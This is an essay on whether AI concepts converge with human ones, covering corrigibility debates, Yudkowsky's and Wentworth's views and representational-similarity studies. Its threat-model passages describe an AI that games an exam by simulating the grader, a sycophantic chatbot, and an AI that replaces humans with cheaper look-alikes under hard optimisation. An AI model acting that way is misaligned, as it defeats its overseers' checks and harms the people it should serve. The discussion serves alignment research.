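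Davis (2026), in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, calls the whole strategy "a bet on generalization". Davis accepts that language models have a nuanced grasp of human values and counts this as good news, but questions whether their concepts match human ones precisely enough to survive a powerful search. Claude and its makers may agree about what is good in the world as it is. But if a future Claude searched a vast number of unfamiliar possibilities for the one it judged best, its choice might seem terrible to people. The same problem arises in searching for the most cat-like image, and it is worst when an AI pursues its own idea of the good instead of deferring to anyone.

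Davis also argues the other side. Human preferences might fail under a powerful search too. Training on a model's ratings instead of human ratings can produce better results, which would be hard to explain if the model's concept of a good answer were superficial. In Davis's toy calculation, a correct morality consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, and each person gets each answer wrong with probability 0.1. The chance that any one person gets them all right is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But if people's mistakes are independent, the majority is almost always right on every question, so a model that learned from everybody could be more reliable than nearly anybody. The same would apply to a concept like harm. However, averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share, and it can't help with cases so new that nobody has written about them.

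Davis wants the constitution to put more weight on corrigibility, so that nobody has to rely yet on Claude's values matching human ones. Corrigibility ought to be simpler than human values as a whole, because any being that built an AI, even an alien, would want to be able to correct it. But human writing may contain hardly any examples of it. Children regularly disobey their parents, and adults cooperate without letting anyone else rewrite what they want. Davis points out that if full corrigibility doesn't already exist in the world, it isn't in the training data either. Davis guesses that the constitution's writers may expect the models they know how to train to be cooperative, as people can be, but not fully corrigible. The constitution already allows for something like this, since Claude may refuse work it finds abhorrent as long as it doesn't lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

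## The view that AI concepts will diverge from human ones

Davis worries about small mismatches between AI and human concepts. In 2022, Yudkowsky expected much larger ones. He wrote that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes this passage, which is item 33 in his list of 43 reasons to think that powerful AI would be lethal. His example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Nobody could read its internal numbers, and he thought that even someone who could would find very little that translated into human thinking.

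In the 2024 post, Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being right that AI concepts will diverge from human ones. Wentworth then imagines a case where a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be too long to fit inside the AI. It would then be impossible to make the AI follow instructions as people mean them or to give it human values, and Wentworth would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable.

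In a milder version of this view, human concepts can be translated into the AI's language, but the translation is long. Picking one concept out of a million equally plausible candidates takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2^20 is about a million. If the shortest description of "human" in the AI's language were 10,000 bits long, training would have to supply roughly 10,000 accurate answers. The difficulty of teaching the concept therefore depends on how far the AI's concepts diverge from ours, as well as on whether they do.

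The 2022 statement looks too strong for the language models that followed. A commenter on the post pointed to work at Anthropic and OpenAI with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler features. The researchers found features that people recognise, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge with links to San Francisco and Alcatraz. The OpenAI paper's first author replied that people were reading too much into this. One neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it was inactive for most uses of the word and turned out to respond to "don't stop" and "won't stop". The 16 million features that OpenAI extracted from GPT-4 also left out much of the model's activity. When the model ran on those features alone, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The rest of the activity could be alien, or researchers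 might not have decoded it yet.

### Electrons, actions and "easy to understand"

Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more moderate than his 2022 statement. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons belong to the part of its ontology that only has to predict the natural world. He expected less agreement on concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on facts about the mind that uses them.

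Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand". How hard a textbook is to understand depends on the reader's memory, background and effort, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He suggested that an AI might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them at all. He also allowed that an AI might have a counterpart to the human concept, since the idea is fairly general.

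A concept is reflective if some step in its definition refers to your own mind. Yudkowsky thinks most people can't spot such a step because they project the concept's boundary onto the world, so that a book's difficulty, for example, seems to be in the book. The discussion gives "appealing" as a second reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Marriage is the doubtful case, since after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that the couple had never been married and a neighbour might say that they had. But the two disagree about which rules count, which has little to do with how their minds work.

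Yudkowsky counts both human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective. Another participant suggested that values might be reflective because much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as being happy or not being in pain. A robot that only wanted less blue in the universe, by contrast, would have to think about itself only if it were blue. If Yudkowsky's grading is right, the AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster would probably keep a concept of the machines in its racks, but might have no concept of an explanation its operators could easily follow.

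A good reply to this is that a concept can be reflective for us without being reflective for an AI. Someone studying an alien species could learn what the aliens found easy to understand without finding the same things easy. Similarly, what is "easy for a human to understand" is a fact about humans, who are part of the AI's environment. Wentworth answered Yudkowsky a year and a half later that even a nonhuman mind might well need this concept to predict people, though he wasn't confident. He agreed that the AI would not use it in its own thinking as people do. The reply largely succeeds, but only for an AI that has some reason to predict people in detail.

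### Whether better predictions need different concepts

One commenter who rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis argued that a powerful AI will aim to predict the world with far less error than human concepts allow. The commenter believes that every ontology accurate enough to do this is very different from ours. On this view, powerful AI systems would end up with concepts similar to one another's, so convergence would be true but human-compatibility would be false.

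Such an AI could still understand people. The commenter compares it to an adult listening to a four-year-old who thinks the government does bad things because it has too many Evil people in it. The adult can follow the theory but would never use it to make a decision. Another commenter imagines a time traveller who tells the pharaoh Khufu that the sun god Ra will send a good harvest, because an explanation involving plant viruses and carbon dioxide might get the traveller executed. If Khufu could read the traveller's brain, he would see the neurons for "Ra" light up and wrongly conclude that they both thought about harvests in the same way. Researchers who find a familiar concept inside a network could make the same mistake about how an AI thinks.

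The argument's weak point is its claim that *every* accurate ontology is very different from ours. Chemists kept the concept of carbon when physicists discovered nuclei. "Evil people" and "Ra" were never much good for predicting governments or harvests, so it isn't surprising that better-informed people dropped them. "Off" is very good for predicting what a machine will do next. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect an AI to discard human concepts that predict badly, but much less reason to expect it to discard those that predict well. Systems that already outperform people in some domain are better evidence on this than analogies. The commenter also marked two steps as missing from the argument, one from a powerful optimiser to goals in an alien ontology and one from those goals to outcomes that people would find worthless.

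A participant called ozziegooen gives a different reply, that a capable AI could translate its concepts into ours on request. Graduate physicists can still answer a mechanics question without bringing in relativity. Similarly, an AI with a better ontology than ours could work out what people would count as "the company" or as "accepting" a plan, and answer questions about its goals in our terms.

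Another commenter pointed out that an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn from our books. It would have to redo science from scratch through slow experiments, which would give people decades to unplug it. An AI that became dangerous quickly would almost certainly have learned from human science, so it could probably understand human concepts. Together, these two replies defeat the claim that human concepts would be untranslatable, but they don't show that the AI would use the translation when it chose what to do.

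### Predicting people without the concept "person"

Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, answered ozziegooen by describing an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Like the molecular simulation in *Alignment By Default*, its model contains all the information about people but doesn't represent a person as a distinct thing. Wentworth added that the AI would not need the concept of a person even to hold a conversation. It could simulate what would happen after each sound it might make, then make the sounds that led to the outcome it wanted. It could pass an exam by simulating the grader as a physical object and writing whatever got the marks. So a fluent conversation doesn't prove that an AI thinks in human concepts.

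Another participant described a case where it would matter whether an AI has the concept of a person, even if it predicts people perfectly. Suppose trainers reward such a model for matching a philosopher's judgements. The model might do this by tracking the philosopher's beliefs, the sound waves in one part of the room, or the contents of the computer memory that stores the philosopher's works. All three methods give the same answers during training. Later the philosopher leaves the room, somebody reuses the memory for something else, and the model has to act on what the philosopher *would* have said. The methods now give different answers, and there is no more feedback to correct a wrong one. A model that had the concept of a person would at least have a simple way to continue.

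No real system could run this simulation. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* explains that in a chaotic system, most large-scale predictions depend on finer details the further ahead you look. A simple example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and dropping the whole-number part each time. Each step moves the digits one place to the left, so after 20 steps the first digit is the one that started in 21st place. If you measured the starting number to only 20 digits, you now know nothing about where the current number lies between 0 and 1. Predicting each further step requires measuring one more digit of the starting number.

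Colliding molecules behave in much the same way, so any real system has to rely on summaries such as a gas's total energy. A bigger computer would not help much, because doubling the precision of every measurement extends the prediction by only one step.

This reply works against the literal quantum simulator, but it doesn't show that an AI with limited computing power would use the same summaries people do. There are many levels of detail between quantum fields and persons. An AI with much more memory than a brain might predict what the night-shift technician will do from thousands of variables about log-ins, sleep and messages, none of which stands for the technician. The summaries that are easy to compute may also differ from one system to another. An AI working at one of these intermediate levels would be less strange than the simulator, but people could still have trouble stating a goal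 in its terms.

### Nearly matching concepts under hard optimisation

One participant asked why this was specific to AI, since no two people have exactly the same concepts either. Most of those who replied said that human brains are built alike, so the differences between people are small. How much difference is too much depends largely on how hard the system searches.

Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping humans around as cheaply as possible, and its concept of "human" agrees with ours in 999 out of every 1,000 possible arrangements of the future. In the remaining one, the AI's concept covers beings that we would not recognise as human. They might need less food and space than we do, so suppose this arrangement is cheaper than all of the others. The AI will then choose such an arrangement as soon as it finds one. If it considers *n* arrangements at random, the chance that it finds at least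 one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 1% for 10 arrangements, 63% for 1,000, and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The AI's concept is equally accurate in all three cases. Similarly, in Wentworth's version of Yudkowsky's story, the AI cares about "humans" in its own sense of the word and replaces us with something that uses fewer resources.

The calculation assumes that the AI would favor the mismatched cases because they take fewer resources than the rest. If they didn't, the AI would pick one about once in 1,000 times, however many cases it considered. The assumption seems reasonable for the concept of a human, because keeping people alive takes a lot of resources and a slightly wrong concept would presumably cover things that take fewer.

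One commenter was not ready to dismiss such a future, because the beings in it might still be human in the ways that matter, as a person whose brain ran on a computer might be. This is possible, but nothing in the argument makes it likely.

Carlsmith offers a more general reply in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Image classifiers misclassify adversarial examples, pictures that would not fool a person, but they are still reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data. AI systems with alien motives might be safe in a similar way. However, people usually find adversarial examples by searching for them, and a powerful AI would do its own searching, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI systems with alien motives could be safe, but he still considers it extremely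 dangerous to rely on such systems when they are smarter than humans.

Wentworth hopes that people can use a concept for alignment even if the AI uses it differently. *The Plan* (2025) describes a possible method, in which researchers would learn to read an AI's internal concepts, look among them for a good target, and then redirect the AI's own search towards it. Engineers could then build a goal out of the concept "human" even if the cluster's AI had formed it only to forecast hospital traffic.

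If an AI has our concepts, this is a good answer to the worry that it won't care about them or won't think with them as we do. But it doesn't answer the optimisation argument, because a concept that was accurate enough for forecasting would become the target of a powerful search, where a near match fails. Another commenter doubted that there would be a single search to redirect, and expected a trained AI to be a mess of patched-together routines. Wentworth would avoid some of the difficulty by using strong AI first for science and engineering, which shouldn't need many reflective concepts.

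### What Yudkowsky and Soares argue now

In his 2024 reply, Yudkowsky guessed that he and Wentworth mostly disagreed about whether current training methods could reliably point an AI in any direction its builders chose, even if the AI's ontology contained a fairly short translation of what they wanted. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and Wentworth answered that he doubted it too.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since made this the centre of their case. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Resources for Chapter 4*, on the book's website, lists the questions it covers, such as why an AI trained to be helpful would end up wanting the wrong things. Critics of the book read it the same way. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) summarise its thesis as a claim about alien entities with preferences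 very different from ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares still use the word "alien", but mostly to describe AI systems' drives. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also on the book's website, they call Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, a "bizarre and sycophantic alien entity". Grok sometimes answered as though it were Musk, and Musk complained that he couldn't fix its problems by rewriting its instructions. This is some evidence that training produces drives nobody intended. It is hardly any evidence that AI systems lack human concepts, because a chatbot that flatters people presumably has a fairly good concept of what pleases them.

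They now hold that AI systems built with today's methods will want things that nobody chose, whether or not the systems understand what people want. This view doesn't depend on the 2022 statement about concepts. One participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, would put the chance of doom above 90% even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true.

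## The view that models agree because they learn from human records

According to the third view, agreement among today's AI systems is poor evidence that the structure of the world favours human concepts, because nearly all of these systems learned from text, photographs and code that people made. Learning from such similar material would lead them to similar concepts whether or not the structure of the world favoured those concepts.

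*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) treats images and text as two projections of one underlying reality, and proposes that vision models and language models grow more alike because both are getting closer to that reality. But most of the images are photographs, and people chose what to photograph and how to frame it. People also wrote the text, largely about the same things. If a vision model and a language model end up with similar concepts of a car, the similarity could come from how people photograph and describe cars. Ordinary cameras also record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see.

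Adding more kinds of data doesn't obviously remove the problem. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures cover much more of the world than family photographs, but people still designed the instruments and chose where to point them. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that nobody can get fully independent training data for models as large as today's. It offers the agreement between vision and language models, whose training data hardly overlap, as partial evidence against the shared-data explanation. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the photographs and the sentences come from the same people.

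The models also have similar architectures. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Untrained networks, whose internal numbers are random, scored 0.864 against one another, while trained ones scored 0.612. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data, but these scores don't fully support that conclusion. An untrained network probably does little more than pass on similarities already in its input, so the higher score doesn't mean that untrained networks shared concepts which training then removed.

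A stronger version of this view is that there may be no single set of concepts that fits the world best. For example, to calculate the entropy of a gas, a physicist has to divide a continuous range of possible states into cells, and the answer depends on their size. But Wentworth's gas example relies on energy, volume and the number of particles, none of which depends on the cells. The argument is more convincing for learners that deal with different parts of the world, since a system that had only modelled galaxies would have as little use for "operator" as Wentworth's islanders have for "snow".

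### Agreement about what?

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that agreement between models does not show what the models represent. It starts from what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose the same brain activity occurs whenever you see a dog, whenever a certain pattern of light reaches your eyes, and sometimes when you see a horse in poor light. The correlations alone don't settle whether the activity stands for dogs, for the pattern of light, or for anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse.

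Measurements of similarity between networks have the same limitation, because they only compare which inputs each network treats as alike. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends partly on what it does for the system and how other parts use it. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that a state can get its function from learning as well as evolution, so an artificial network could have real representations. To show that one does, researchers would have to find the parts of the network that carry a concept and trace how they contribute to success or failure at particular tasks. Without that work, the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

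This matters for safety for the same reason as it did with the model trained on a philosopher's judgements. Suppose two AI systems that could run the hospitals' computing cluster both have an internal signal for "operator" that responds to text written in an operator's style. Once other AI systems begin to write that way, the two systems could both be wrong about who is in charge and still agree with each other.

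### What should happen without the records

If shared records explain the agreement, today's models have similar concepts of humans, harm and shutdown because people often write about them. The agreement is useful, but on this view it depends on how companies train their systems. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, as some game-playing systems have done without records of human games, might never form these concepts. For a system first trained on human text, the concepts might become less useful after long training in a simulation where nobody could be hurt.

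The three views make different predictions. Wentworth's hypothesis implies that learners without human records should still form the concept "human" if they have to deal with humans. Yudkowsky's 2022 statement implies that powerful systems should have alien concepts even when they learn from our books. The third view implies that a system's concepts should depend on its training data. The most informative experiments would train systems without human records and then look for one of the concepts that a modest safety goal needs.

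Even on the third view, concepts need not fade quickly. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that after a model of atoms was trained further on new data, its internal features kept a strong bias from the original training. If language models behave similarly, the order of training would matter, and a system trained first on human text could keep much of what it learned from it. Because the finding comes from a model of atoms, it is only modest evidence about concepts of people.

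### Models that predict the results of actions

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied systems that learn to predict what happens next when a robot or simulated object moves in a certain way. In each system, an image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses recent frames and actions to predict the numbers for the next frame. The team kept the predictor's design the same and varied the encoder, using several sizes of DINOv2 along with SigLIP, MAE and ResNet, which earlier researchers had trained in quite different ways. They froze the encoders and trained the predictors on five simulated tasks: two navigation tasks, pushing a block, handling a rope, and handling loose grains.

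To see whether the predictors were becoming more alike, the team checked whether each one placed the same situations close together as a reference predictor did. The reference predictor used the small version of DINOv2, which the team chose because it planned well. Over ten rounds of training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to the reference on most tasks. The ResNet predictor remained very different, which suggests that the encoder's architecture still mattered.

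The similarity might have come from the encoders, so Li and colleagues measured agreement between those too. Agreement across models was usually lower in the predictors after one round of training than in the encoders, then often rose by the tenth round. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders over the same period. This is fairly good evidence that learning to predict the results of actions produced some of the agreement. But in runs of up to 50 rounds, agreement rose, fell or levelled off depending on the model and task.

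They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to translate between them. The table shows how often the combined model reached its goal in the two navigation tasks, PointMaze and Wall.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
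| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Before the team split them, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models both succeeded every time in PointMaze. In Wall, DINOv2 succeeded 90% of the time and SigLIP 86%. The joined models kept much of this ability in PointMaze, the easier task. In Wall, every combination lost much of it, and those that began with MAE, the weakest planner of the three, almost always failed.

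The encoders in this experiment had already learned from human records. They had trained on photographs, and SigLIP had also learned to match images with text. The predictors shared a design and learned from the same simulated environments, so even the new agreement might reflect this shared data. None of the five tasks contained a person, an injury or an off-switch. The study is evidence that models converge on how objects move, but it does not show whether a learner without human records would form the concept "operator".

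Learning a variety of tasks may also make models more alike. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes networks that each learned one, two or three tasks. Networks that had learned two tasks resembled one another more than networks that had learned only one, even when the networks being compared had no task in common. So an AI that does many jobs in a hospital might develop more standard concepts than one that does a single job. However, all the networks had the same architecture, so the result covers only part of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims.

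### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models are further removed from human writing. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven potentials trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, using more than 280,000 atoms in 27,000 structures. All seven grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine in a smooth sequence. An untrained network showed no such pattern. The models agreed much less about detail, with every pair sharing less than 38% of each atom's nearest neighbours.

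Part of this agreement could be trivial, because such models typically receive each atom's atomic number as an input. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, removed this information from two models, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, by subtracting from each atom's representation the average for its element. Near the input, a similarity score fell from 0.862 to 0.004, so almost all of the apparent agreement there came from the atomic numbers. Some agreement survived deeper in the networks, where the models shared 38% of an atom's ten nearest neighbours at the best-matching layers and 25% at the final layers, compared with 0.25% expected by chance.

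Although most neighbours differed, the two models held similar information. Stepurko and Laulainen trained simple predictors of nine properties, such as density and whether a material is a metal, on one model's representations, then tested them on the other model's representations after a linear translation. In one direction, the scores for all nine properties changed by no more than 0.05. In the other, eight changed by no more than 0.06. If safety concepts transferred this way, an engineer could find "operator" in one system and carry it over to another.

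The translation seems essential. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) gave 36 pretrained models observations of the same astronomical objects from different surveys. In all 139 comparisons, the models grouped the objects similarly across surveys at some depth. The team then trained predictors of redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, on one survey and applied them unchanged to another. The mean R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average, was about 0.5 within a survey. Between surveys every score was negative, with a median of −1.43. A predictor of "operator" might fail just as badly if engineers reused it in a new setting without checking it there.

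*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons and the most useful for separating the views. It examined 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. As materials models became better at predicting energies, they became more like the best model, which Wentworth would expect. But on familiar materials, models with different architectures and the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture and different data did. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did poorly and had similar representations that left out important information, and architecture affected their similarity more than training data did.

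These results count against the narrow claim that models agree *only* because people wrote their training data. They fit quite well with a broader version of the third view, in which models share whatever their data have in common. ORB-v3 and UMA-S, for example, both learned from a collection of calculations called OMat24. Human records were mostly absent from the training data, although a few of the 59 models were language models. People still chose which materials to simulate and which approximations to use. Nobody tested a concept of humans, harm or shutdown. Yudkowsky could accept these results, since he said in 2024 that he would not be surprised to find electrons among an AI's concepts.

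### People are part of the environment

The best reply to the third view is that any AI people use will have people in its environment, whatever it learned from. The cluster's AI could train entirely on its own experience and still learn that some processes stop when certain people log in, that the night shift responds more slowly, and that repairs follow complaints. Humans built the machines it runs and will keep changing them. An AI that ignored people would repeatedly fail to predict events it could otherwise predict, so it has a practical reason to model them.

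This reply is strong for a system that keeps learning while people work around it. It is weaker for one that learns in a simulation without people and starts work afterwards, because training may have fixed its goals before it had any concept of a person. The reply also doesn't guarantee that the AI will learn the concepts we want. To predict interruptions, the AI needs to know when a stop command will arrive, but perhaps not whether a person or a script sends it. Harm is even harder to learn, because the data that the cluster's AI sees will clearly show a failed disk but may contain no trace of a patient who suffers because of a delayed test result.

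Researchers could test the reply with a small change to the world-model experiment. They could add a character who sometimes halts the robot and a timer that also halts it, then train the whole system without photographs or text. If differently built systems all learned to represent the character separately from the timer, human records would not be necessary for at least a simple concept of an operator. If all the systems represented the halt but only those with pretrained encoders represented the character separately, the third view would seem to hold for operators but not for shutdown.

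## How similar the representations of different models are

Researchers have compared models of ordinary pictures and text in much the same way as they have compared models of atoms. Most of this work starts from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a paper by four researchers at MIT. Its title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and models learn to represent the real things behind them.

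The MIT team gave three reasons to expect models to converge. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for one, so models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to differ. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which rules out many strange ones.

They also worked out what happens to an idealised learner that sees pairs of observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together. Under mild conditions, the best such learner represents two observations, a and b, so that the similarity of their representations equals, up to a constant,

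log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If umbrellas and wet streets occur together eight times as often as chance would produce, the value is log 8, whether the learner looks at photographs or reads words. Two such learners would agree about every similarity. But the argument requires that photographs and words each preserve all the information about the underlying events, and the team conceded that they don't. For example, it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

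### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model encode their inputs as lists of numbers that can't be compared directly, so the team compared which inputs each model treats as alike. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each image, they found the ten other images with the nearest encodings, and they did the same for each caption. If three of the ten images nearest to a picture of a lighthouse belong to the same pairs as three of the ten captions nearest to its caption, the lighthouse pair scores 0.3. The neighbour overlap is the average score over all 1,024 pairs.

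The representations of language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with those of vision models. Longer and more detailed captions also raised this overlap. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones varied more.

However, the highest score on the Wikipedia pairs was only 0.16, so the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. The team left open whether this was strong agreement hidden by noise or poor agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

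### Similarity that arises by chance

To interpret a score of 0.16, we need to know what two unrelated models would get. Suppose someone shuffles the captions so that each image has a random one. Any particular neighbour of an image then has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among the ten neighbours of its caption. With k neighbours and n pairs, the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,023 ≈ 0.0098

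So the top score was about sixteen times the chance level. Agreement about neighbours was clearly real, even if it was far from complete.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that other measures have a much higher chance level. A popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar every pair of inputs is in one model with how similar it is in the other. CKA is a global measure because it includes inputs that are far apart, whereas neighbour overlap is local. It tends to give higher scores to wide networks, which use more numbers to represent each input. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the average CKA under random pairing, which is roughly the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, two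 unrelated representations would score about 0.10 if each used 100 dimensions and about 0.49 if each used 500.

Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will be high by chance even if the networks' representations are unrelated. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so the scores could rise with capability even if the representations don't become more similar.

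Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times, searching all the layers again after each shuffle, and taking as a threshold the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. They applied this to 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. Before correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after correction, so the models agreed on which inputs were near each other but not on how near they were. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge only on who is near whom.

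### Whether the correction went too far

The correction can itself reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30. The larger model has the higher raw score but the lower corrected score, 0.14 compared with 0.22 for the small model. Shi and colleagues argue that something like this happened to CKA. When researchers search all the layers, the threshold is near the chance level of whichever layers use the most dimensions. A few such layers can therefore raise the threshold for a match found elsewhere in the network.

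They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model. A value of 1 means similarity always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Size in parameters | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
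| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers, or only last layers, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

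The LLaMA-1 figure comes from only three model sizes, which can be ranked in six orders, so a perfect trend would appear by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the trend would keep its sign if they corrected each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed to −0.88.

Another of their results is a problem for everyone in this dispute, because it shows that the trend with model size can depend on how the representations are processed. The original method clips extreme values in a representation before comparing it with others. With clipping, similarity between the middle layers of BLOOMZ and the vision models rose with size, with trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92, so the direction reversed even for neighbour overlap, which was supposed to be the reliable measure. Models do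 seem to share far more neighbours than chance would produce, but it is much less certain that the share will keep growing as models improve.

### Larger test sets and finer distinctions

With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. For example, the set might contain only one other car to match with a photograph of a car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with millions of images. The vision model then finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

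On the original 1,024 pairs, the overlap between one vision model and one language model was 0.135. With 15 million candidates it fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so agreement is possible even when the set is large.

However, ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, because it selects the nearest one in 1.5 million instead of the nearest 1%. When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the set, the overlap stayed about the same at every size. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The typical overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew, which they attribute at least partly to the finer scale of the test. This is a fair point about the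 method, but it doesn't contradict the main finding that vision and language models have similar broad groupings but are much less similar in which items within them are closest.

Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, to see what the models share. They expressed agreement between vision and language models as a percentage of the agreement between two good vision models. It was 83 to 92% by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between images, but only 51 to 58% by a measure that ranks all the distances from smallest to largest. More detailed captions increased agreement until they reached 100 to 250 words, but longer ones did not increase it further.

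They also found that agreement on the ranking of distances inside a single class was 77 to 85% of the vision level, about as good as agreement on the layout of the classes themselves. So the results don't divide simply into coarse agreement and fine disagreement. The models seem to agree least when one ranking has to cover everything at once.

The reported rise in overlap with capability also weakened when Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia pairs. Recent models no longer followed the earlier trend between overlap and scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think that poor captions partly explain this. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model, and correlated neighbour overlap with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation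 was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when another model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Overlap had no significant correlation with scores on a mathematics test.

This restores the trend for newer models, but only on small test sets of 1,024 pairs each, and it doesn't show that the models agree on fine distinctions. Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached an overlap above 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. The first score was higher than the scores for CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to give matching images and captions similar representations. About 100 dimensions held most of what the vision and language models shared,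 out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models.

### Shared links and shared distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could be the cause when one trend survives correction and the other doesn't. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The study connected all the images in a minimum spanning tree, which is the network with the shortest possible total length of links. It did the same for the captions, then counted the links that appeared in both trees.

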